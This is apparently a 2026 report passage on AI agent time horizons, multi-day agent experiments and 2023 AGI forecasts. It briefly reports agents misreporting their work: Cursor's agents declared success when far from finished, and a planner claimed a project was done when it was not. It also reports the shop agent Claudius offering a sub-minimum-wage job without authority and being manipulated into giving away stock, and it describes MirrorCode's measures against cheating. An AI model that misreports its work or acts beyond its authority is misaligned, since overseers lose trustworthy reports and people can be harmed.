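In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. For matching models at 80% success, Naam calculates that horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. For the best models as of 1 September, Naam puts the 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

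The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than a METR measurement. It looks too high. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours. That is still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's main point holds.

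The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, or about a twentieth of a working week. That is about ten times their 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Success therefore falls more slowly with task length inside OpenAI than on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's agents also fail at many short tasks. Length seems to predict difficulty less well at OpenAI, which fits the large difference between checking training runs and writing inference code.

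### Why the workplace figures are lower

Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks have a clear goal and need little outside context. METR scores each one on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. By contrast, a researcher at OpenAI may ask for a change whose success depends on an undocumented decision from last month, or on what a colleague plans to do next.

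METR's standard of success also differs from a user's. METR counts a run as successful if its scoring program gives a passing score, but someone who asks for code also wants it to be readable, fit the rest of the project and need no repairs. Agents scored substantially lower when METR had people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

METR and OpenAI may also count different people's time. METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a job that takes a newcomer eight hours and an insider two would count as an eight-hour task for METR and a two-hour task for OpenAI. METR's horizons would then be four times as long even if the agents did equally well in both places.

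Employees also choose which tasks to give agents. Some of these may be impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses, whereas METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its set. Impossible tasks would make the workplace figures look worse than they should. But researchers may also withhold tasks they expect agents to get wrong, which would make the figures look better.

A lack of computing power is a less likely explanation, at least at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. The figures also don't cover every leading company. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and METR had to redact much of a November study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.

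These differences could plausibly explain a large part of the gap. To find out how large, someone would have to give the same agents the same tasks under both sets of rules. Until then, METR's horizons are best read as estimates of what agents can do when the task is clear and a computer can check the result.

Naam argues that workplace horizons are also growing much more slowly than METR's. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far less between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's results on tasks of two to four hours suggest faster growth. The success rate on these tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, which nearly tripled the odds of success. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, as in the worked example, that rise is equivalent to the horizon doubling about every 4.6 months. This is not far from METR's pace, although the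 mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what to give the agents.

Both trends can be real if agents have learned to do many medium-length tasks that they used to fail, without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Teams that check everything their agents produce would already have noticed a big improvement, while teams that want to stop checking would have noticed much less.

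## Agents left to work for days

In 2026, several companies let agents work for days without anyone directing each step, then published the results. The table compares four of these experiments, mostly using figures from the people who ran them. The browser's cost is an outside estimate from Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026).

| Experiment | Goal | Agents at once | Clock time | Cost |
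|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, January | Build a web browser | About 2,000 at the peak | 1 week | Several million dollars |
| Anthropic, February | Build a compiler for the language C | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| METR and Epoch AI, from April | Rebuild existing programs | 1 | 14 hours and 19 days, in two examples | $251 and $2,600 |
| OpenAI, September | Solve the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | 88 hours | "Millions of dollars" |

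### Cursor's web browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI code editor company Cursor, started the browser as a side project. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes first trying a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, with repeated prompts to keep going. The agent lost track of what it was doing, often declared success when it was far from finished, and got stuck on difficult details. Lin then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and to a harness that could run many agents at once.

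The blogger Simon Willison interviewed Lin about the week-long run. Each machine ran about 300 agents, and different machines worked on different parts of the browser. According to Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, people could stop a run after it started but couldn't steer it. Between runs, they rewrote the instructions and redesigned the harness. The agents could check their work mainly by consulting the official web standards, comparing screenshots of their pages with correct ones, and running the compiler for Rust, the strict programming language they were using.

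The browser could load pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because an agent had switched off the unfinished part that handled it. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", and another Cursor engineer told Fortune that he would not replace Chrome with it, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

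Two days after Cursor announced the project, a developer tried to build the browser from its published code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the developer then checked the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) and found none that compiled cleanly.

This was partly due to the design. When Lin required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system as many agents tried to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin therefore let agents save code with small errors and rely on others to repair them. Lin reports that the number of errors stayed low and steady, but the code was perhaps rarely free of them. Lin accepts that such a system needs a separate, cleaned-up version for release. Outsiders did not have one when they first tried the browser.

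The amount of code was also a poor guide to what the agents had achieved. Software Improvement Group counted over three million lines, which it says would take about 110 person-years to write. It rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems it sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. In *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst told The Register that the browser projects Ladybird and Servo did much more with about a million lines each. Later in January, Willison (2026) described a basic page renderer that one engineer and one agent had built in three days with 20,000 lines.

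The browser was not entirely original either. The agents used existing software for some of the page layout and for running JavaScript, because Lin had not told them which parts they had to write themselves.

### How Cursor's agents divided the work

Lin tried several ways of organising the agents. At first they all had the same role and used one shared file to record who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two could edit it at once. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as one to three would have. They also tended to make small, safe changes, so none of them took on the hard parts.

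Lin next gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This worked better, but the slowest worker held up everyone else and the plan could not change partway through a round. Lin then merged the planner and executor into one agent, which had too much to do. It stopped assigning tasks, did the work itself, and reported that the project was finished when it was not.

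In the final design, a planner at the top divides the project into parts and can give each part to another planner, which can divide it again. Planners write no code. A worker receives one task, does it in its own copy of the project, and sends its planner a report on what it did and any potential problems it found. Workers do not communicate with each other. Lin also tried having one agent check and combine all the changes, but removed that agent because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

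In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suspects that this design helps mainly by saving space in the context window, and less by letting many agents work at once. A planner's window does not fill up with details of the code, and a worker can use its whole window for one narrow job.

Good division of labour matters a great deal, as Cursor found in July when it compared its old harness with an improved one. Agents in each harness had to build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored the results with a large set of database queries the agents did not know about.

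With the model Grok 4.5, the old harness made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new one in the same period. Most of this work was wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same piece of code in incompatible ways. One file accounted for 7,771 of these. Planners also duplicated one another's work, producing three separate packages for handling database queries, before Cursor stopped the run.

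The new harness had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and answered 80% of the test queries correctly. It sent conflicts to a neutral agent, stopped agents from adding to overgrown files until those files were split up, and had planners record design decisions in shared documents. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model doing the work, both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908. The browser was built with an earlier version of the old harness, so some of the browser's code was probably duplicated work too.

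All four combinations of models that Cursor tried in the new harness eventually passed every test, at costs from $1,339 to $10,565. The cheapest combination used an expensive model only for planning. Cursor had hoped to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model got into runaway loops, and Cursor didn't have time to adjust the prompts for it.

### A C compiler built by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes 16 agents that worked without planners, each running in an endless loop. As in Anthropic's earlier harness, an agent began each session by reading the project's progress notes. It claimed a task by creating a small file named after the task, did the work, combined its changes with the other agents' changes, and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made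 the second agent choose another.

Locking had failed at Cursor with about the same number of agents. It probably worked here because each task had its own lock, so an agent that held one for too long blocked only that task.

This arrangement worked early on, when the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could fix a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they were no faster than a single agent.

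Carlini divided the job with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault had to involve the files in that selection. Each agent could search for bugs in a different set of files.

Carlini did not direct the agents' steps, but he put most of his effort into tests and other feedback that would let them work without him. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that did this. He kept the test output short to save space in the context window. He also added a quick option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents left alone would spend hours on testing. The title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is a fair description of his limited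 role.

After nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build Doom and a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last stages of compiling were unreliable. Even with all optimisations switched off, GCC produced more efficient programs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the repairs often broke something else, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6.

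In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini himself thought the code was reasonable but nowhere near the standard of an expert Rust programmer.

### Rebuilding existing programs

MirrorCode tests whether one agent can complete a large project by itself. METR and Epoch AI developed it, and Rein (2026) announced it in *MirrorCode* in April. The agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and try its own version on a set of visible tests. When the agent's context window fills up, the harness summarises the history.

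The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original. About a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent cannot succeed by storing the expected answers. The new program is scored on a separate system without the original, so an agent cannot secretly run the original instead. The researchers also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded, according to Epoch AI.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* calls this near-perfect, though it does not strictly count as a solution. Epoch estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work.

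Even the low end of that range, about 80 working hours, is several times the 12-hour time horizon that METR estimated for the previous model, Opus 4.6. But one success does not show that the model would succeed half the time on tasks of that length. The agent also had an unusual advantage, since it could settle any question about what the program should do by running the original.

Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, at 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 466* that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

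The originals are open-source, so the models may have seen their code in training, and Epoch cannot rule out that this helped. But the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly under these equations. OpenAI's agents proved that it doesn't always do so, because its speed can grow without limit in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it.

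OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that began on 1 September with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. The agents could run code and search a stored copy of the internet.

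People made several important decisions along the way. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the solution to the related problem. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

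The agents found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that credit for the result is in dispute because OpenAI began after hearing rumours about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

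The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, enough to fill a million-token context window 130,000 times. Each agent could therefore have read only a tiny part of the work. OpenAI has not published an exact cost. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, although OpenAI used a different, unreleased model.

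### Running a real shop

Nothing can check a shop manager's decisions the way a proof checker checks a proof. Profits arrive slowly and depend on customers as well as on the manager, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. In the first phase of Project Vend, which lasted about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

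Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, reported that December, in which newer models ran the business for several months. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and compare suppliers' prices in a web browser. The shop expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer. A second agent that designed T-shirts and other branded goods also did well. A third agent, acting as chief executive, was much less useful. It was meant to stop Claudius from being too generous, but approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It and Claudius also sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". The chief executive agent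 ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Claudius still believed too much of what people told it. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried, without authority, to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below the minimum wage. It was also ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. People had to approve every purchase, stock the shelves and repeatedly get the agents out of trouble. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

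In 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco with a Claude-based agent called Luna as manager. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten its own attendance policy until someone reminded it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker. Luna also had trouble acting without direct prompts (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). In September, a visitor from the news site SFGate found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

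The best agents make good profits in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. The real shop also had to attract customers, manage staff and sell things people wanted, so the simulation seems a poor guide to how an agent would run a real shop.

### One long task or many short ones

The C compiler took two weeks, but the work was split into sessions that averaged about 2.7 hours, assuming all 16 agents ran without a break. Each session relied on the code, notes and tests that earlier ones had left. Work on the browser was also split up. After 46 hours, one of Cursor's machines had finished 232 separate tasks and had 111 more in progress.

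Such a project can survive many failed sessions, because the tests expose mistakes that later sessions can repair. A two-week run is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do an undivided two-week task. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, which had not been divided, they got stuck until Carlini found a way to split it up. Still, the compiler was more than a set of unrelated jobs, because later sessions had to build on earlier ones. The agents had the most trouble with this. Repairs to the compiler broke features that had worked, and the first version of Cursor's browser had a basic structure that could not support a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions.

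MirrorCode is closer to one long task, since a single agent has to design and build the whole program. But the agent can run the visible tests at any time, so it never has to work for long without feedback.

The results were most dependable where a computer could check the whole goal, as in MirrorCode and the Navier–Stokes proof. The compiler's tests checked whether programs worked but not how fast they ran, and speed was one of the compiler's main weaknesses. Agents building the browser could check a screenshot or whether some code compiled, but the harness did not require the whole browser to compile before they moved on.

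The software projects also benefited from work that people had done long before the agents started. The agents writing the C compiler could check it against GCC and decades of test suites, MirrorCode's agents had the original programs, and Cursor's browser agents had detailed web standards. A company that wants a new kind of product would have to write much of the specification and many of the tests itself.

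## The forecasts of 2023 and how they turned out

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* gave one of the shortest timelines of 2023. He guessed that agents would start to matter economically once they could use something like a GPT-4.5, or in "something like a year" if that model took a long time to arrive. Until then, he expected them to be overhyped and useful mainly for bounded tasks with people checking the results.

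He was slightly early. In a later review of the debate that Habryka published, Ajeya Cotra wrote that by about the end of 2024, programmers she knew were regularly giving agents jobs that would take a person up to an hour, and getting real value from them.

Mowshowitz also relayed a much longer-range forecast from Sarah Constantin, who expected no dangerous, truly goal-driven AI in the 2020s and probably none in the 2030s. It will be years before we know whether she was right.

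### Rickard's ten years

In *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out*, Matt Rickard compared agents with self-driving cars, which had taken far longer than enthusiasts expected. His forecast was only about complete autonomy. He thought partial automation was already useful, as in his Honda Civic, which could keep its lane and its distance from the car in front, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

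Much of his case was a list of missing infrastructure. Developers had no dependable way to turn ordinary language into commands and wrote prompts by trial and error. They needed a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running generated code safely), a permissions system, and software that could recover when a long job crashed. Most online services also lacked an API, an interface that lets one program use another.

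Cost was another problem. Rickard imagined an agent that sends a full prompt of 8,000 tokens every second, at an average price of 5 cents per 1,000 tokens, or 40 cents per prompt. Over a working year of 2,087 hours, or about 7.5 million seconds, the agent would cost $3,005,280.

That figure was too high even in 2023, because each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. At that speed, the same agent would have cost about $300,000. Prices have since fallen a lot. Anthropic's 16 compiler-building agents cost just under $20,000 for two weeks, which is less than $4 per agent-hour if they ran without a break. At that rate, one agent would cost under $8,000 for the working year in Rickard's estimate. But people now run far more agents, so total spending can still be high. OpenAI's median researcher, at $2,400 a day, would use over $600,000 worth of AI in a working year at list prices.

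Developers have also built much of the infrastructure on the list. Harnesses run commands, request permission and keep logs that remain after a crash. Agents still fail at many desktop tasks, but they can operate websites and desktop programs made for people, so the shortage of APIs matters less than Rickard expected.

The forecast is undecided until 2033. Google's engineers still had to help with most code changes in October 2026, so complete autonomy has not arrived even in programming. But Rickard did not list most of the obstacles that remain. He wrote a good deal about permissions and workflow software, and almost nothing about agents that misjudge their own work or fail to learn from it.

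### Suleyman's million-dollar test

In July 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of what an AI can do instead of what it can say (*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, 2023). He thought language models had nearly passed the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In his version, someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months.

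The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve some decisions, open a bank account and sign documents, but the AI would do all the other work. Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away", which would have been July 2025.

None of the experiments with real shops has come close. Claudius still needed people to approve every purchase after its results improved, and Luna's shop was losing money fast in September 2026. Agents have done much better in simulations. GPT-6.1 Sol increased its starting money nearly eightfold in 180 simulated days, but it only had to choose and stock existing products.

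Suleyman expected the main technical difficulties to be planning across many goals, reliable memory and up-to-date data on parts and logistics. He did not mention gullibility, which was one of Claudius's worst problems. He thought a pause would probably be necessary before anyone released such a system.

His wording makes the prediction hard to score. "As little as two years" is a lower limit, so the prediction could still be right if it took longer, and he did not specify whether the million had to be sales or profit. A single success might also be luck. If a hundred companies each gave an agent $100,000, one agent might sell a product that became a craze.

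The idea was already circulating when Suleyman wrote. Mowshowitz had quoted the programmer Amjad Masad, who called making money the ultimate test for an agent, and had asked readers to decide in advance whether a success would worry them. One reader answered that they would be only a little alarmed if the agent made money by spotting overlooked bargains, but very alarmed if it did so by manipulating people.

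### Medians of 4, 13 and 40 years

The fullest dispute took place in November 2023, in the debate that Habryka arranged and published. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and the Epoch researcher Ege Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, regardless of how soon employers would switch to it.

Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. If AI cannot do this work by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo will have been either unlucky or wrong, but that one result will not be enough to tell which. Erdil's forecast was especially spread out, with a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

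Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model like Cotra's 2020 one, which forecasts AI from the computing needed to train it. They thought companies could increase their computing quickly for a few years just by spending more. By about 2027, a single training run might cost tens of billions of dollars, and companies would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories before increasing their computing much further.

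Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI able to do the remote jobs would arrive before this quick growth ran out. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra pointed out that the difference between 25% and 50% is hard to argue about, because one modest piece of evidence that only one of them had noticed could account for it.

Erdil thought there was only a 50% chance that the computing model included most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If not, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he based his forecast on the long waits typical of technologies that seem possible but that nobody has a plan for building. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than three or 300. Erdil replied that his median essentially reflected the odds at which he would intuitively bet.

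### Trends against unforeseen obstacles

Much of the argument concerned Hofstadter's law, the joke that a project always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Cotra thought that Kokotajlo's forecast left hardly any room for such delays. She said that when a forecast is only four years out, almost every doubt pushes the date later, because it can't move much earlier. She also worried that he was reasoning as people had about self-driving cars, when they saw how the cars could be made to work and thought they were only a few years away.

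Kokotajlo answered that the law applies to plans, not trends. People underestimate how long a series of steps will take when they imagine carrying it out, he said, but nobody who projects decades of steady improvement in computer chips forward halves the projected rate to allow for surprises. He said he had already corrected the part of his forecast that relied on a plan. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and arrived at 2027. He was willing to add a few more years, but not 15.

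He did concede one mistake of this kind. He had assumed that at least one company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI, and now thought he had overlooked how much tedious work and hesitation would get in the way.

Erdil's doubts rested partly on odd gaps in what models could do. GPT-4 could write working programs but reportedly could not play noughts and crosses properly. In the comments, where Kokotajlo and others continued the debate, readers who tested this found that GPT-4 could follow the rules but often missed winning moves unless they explained the strategy in great detail. Erdil expected similar gaps to appear when companies tried to use AI in ordinary jobs.

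Cotra shared some of this concern. People can learn to run companies even though human brains evolved for life on the savannah, and she thought models had nothing like that ability to transfer what they know. But she disagreed with Erdil that an AI would need this ability to speed up AI research. She thought the first AI to do so might be excellent at coding because of its training and good at little else, much as a grizzly bear is very good at catching salmon but not at learning new trades. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if, in 2025, an AI became decent at an unfamiliar type of video game after about an hour of play.

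Extrapolating trends has worked better for things that are easy to measure. In Erdil's median scenario, AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and in ten years an AI company might earn about $30 billion a year. Less than three years later, systems from two Chinese companies had perfect scores at the Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in three months.

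Erdil's predictions about what would go wrong were more accurate. He predicted that AI systems around 2030 might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to fix complex code that runs too slowly, or have poor instincts about which research to pursue. Agents are now much more coherent than he suggested. But they still have trouble with code that has to run fast, as OpenAI's inference tasks and Anthropic's compiler showed, and Epoch AI found their research judgement weak.

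### A scenario in six stages

During the debate, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario and asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if each stage came true. He wanted to find out which events would change their minds. He later stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment and not his median forecast, though his median was only about a year slower.

| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
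|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (November 2023) | – | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Third quarter of 2024 | Further training makes it a general assistant that can work in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025 | A bigger model in a better harness plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
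| 4. Third quarter of 2025 | Millions of people treat it as a colleague, and AI researchers are reportedly twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026 | It does nearly all the AI research at the company that made it | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's probabilities rose fairly evenly because she found every stage plausible and doubted mainly the speed. Erdil's jumped from 30% to 95% at the fifth stage. He took that stage to mean that AI was doing practically all the work of running an AI company, and he could not imagine that happening before AGI. He said his figure would be lower if AI did only the research.

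Neither the fifth nor the sixth stage happened on time. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. The fourth stage is harder to judge. In 2026, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached it, a few months late, except that models were not yet learning continuously from their work.

Erdil warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to score, and he was right. He could no longer remember what he had pictured at the fourth stage when he answered 30%, but thought it was probably something more impressive. He judged that progress had been faster than he expected in 2023, at about the 75th to 80th percentile of his forecast. Progress would have had to be above the 90th percentile to justify a rise from 6% to 30%.

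### Machine-learning engineers and week-long projects

In a comment on the debate, Kokotajlo described a more practical test that he and Erdil had come up with over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who did not write code, had many ideas for AI safety experiments and could have run most of them with the help of a few machine-learning engineers. He and Erdil asked when AI would be able to replace those engineers, writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results.

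Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not. The deadline is around the end of 2027, so the test is undecided, but the evidence favours Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's version of the test lets a person answer questions and reject bad results, so it is easier to pass than OpenAI's tests of agents working without help. But the result would be hard to judge, because only Kokotajlo knows what his experiments are and how many count as "most".

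Steve Newman used the week-long software project as his test case. In the same comments, he argued that language models lacked both the long-term memory such projects need and the ability to work by exploration, as a programmer does by trying something, learning from the result and changing course. He compared GPT-4 as a coder to a robot that is fairly good with a chisel but might not soon become a great sculptor.

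Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, thought coding was a significant part of research there and that models would soon learn many of the parts they could not yet do. He saw progress on both of the abilities Newman thought models lacked, and expected more within one to three years. He wrote that he would admit he had been completely wrong if four years passed without further progress.

When they discussed a bet, Newman suggested that it be about the longest tasks an agent could complete by itself 80% of the time. A task's length would be the time it took an engineer who already knew the project. Newman expected slow progress. He argued that language models had improved so quickly because they had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and that there was no similar supply of examples of week-long work.

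Kokotajlo has already been right about the progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes agents' progress on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but now expects it to be considerably faster.

Agents have not met Newman's stricter standard. The tasks they complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, probably take a person no more than about ten hours, and would take less for an engineer who already knew the project. Newman also doubted that AI could do 99% of remote jobs by late 2027. That question is still open, but he looks likely to be right, although agents have got around their lack of built-in memory more easily than he expected.

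### Whether anyone would use unreliable agents

Another objection was that even capable agents would have little effect, because nobody would trust them. In the later reviews that accompany the debate Habryka published, Cotra wrote that she had heard this from many sceptics. They thought AI was too unreliable and risky for most people to use, so its effects on research or industry would come much later than its test scores suggested.

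She had dismissed this argument but now found it matched her own experience. She still used search engines far more than language models, even for complex subjects, because the models made things up. The argument might also explain why some of her friends got more out of coding agents than the large AI companies did. Another participant, who let agents run freely on his own computers, suggested that the companies did not want to be as reckless as he was. Cotra thought such problems might delay the effects of AI by one to five years.

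Kokotajlo was mostly unconvinced. He had never claimed that the AI of the time was reliable. He expected that by the end of 2025 an AI would do very well on tests of research engineering and write whole papers by itself. But he expected the papers to be buggy and nearly always unimportant, so no company would put the AI in charge of expensive computers. He thought AI might be able to do such research reliably about two years later. Programmers at the leading companies were already using AI heavily despite its faults.

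Programming has since gone much as Kokotajlo expected. The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest there, because a car's mistake can kill someone within a second, whereas a programmer can throw away bad code. A programming agent can therefore be useful at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable on the road. The sceptics' argument is stronger for work where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, such as buying stock for a shop.

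### Cotra's and Erdil's reviews

Around the start of 2025, the participants looked back at their forecasts. Cotra had begun funding new agent benchmarks around the time of the debate, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected that by the end of 2024 agents would be reliable at moderately difficult half-hour tasks but would struggle with anything over an hour. She had also expected them to take two to three years to master the benchmarks. By the time she looked back, they seemed likely to do it in one to one and a half years, almost twice as fast.

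Max Nadeau objected that results on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, did not support this. In a recent test, models had failed all ten attempts at almost every challenge that took people more than 40 minutes. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo, replied that the human times came from the fastest professional teams. An ordinary professional might need hours for a challenge listed at 30 minutes, so both claims could be true.

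Cotra had been too optimistic about consumer products. She had expected that at about the same time as AI could do half-hour coding tasks, an assistant would be able to book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough that she would use it, but no such assistant had appeared. She wrote that people often assume a technology will be slightly useful to them long before it becomes very powerful, and that this was happening for programmers but not for many others. She would have adopted Kokotajlo's forecast if the assistants had arrived along with the faster benchmark results. Their absence troubled Kokotajlo less, because in 2021 he had predicted that useful assistants would not arrive until around the beginning of 2026.

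Erdil shortened his median from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown and models' reasoning had improved faster than he expected. He did not shorten it further because models' ability to stay coherent over long tasks still seemed to be improving on trend. One commenter replied that the trend was rapid. METR's time horizon had reached 40 minutes and was doubling about every 200 days, so in about four years agents might do a day's work as well as a professional. METR's estimate passed eight hours much sooner, in February 2026, though only at a 50% chance of success.

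Cotra admits that she was too cautious again in January 2026, when she forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had raised that figure slightly in case progress had sped up. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. With ten more months of rapid progress to come, she then raised her guess to over 100 hours.

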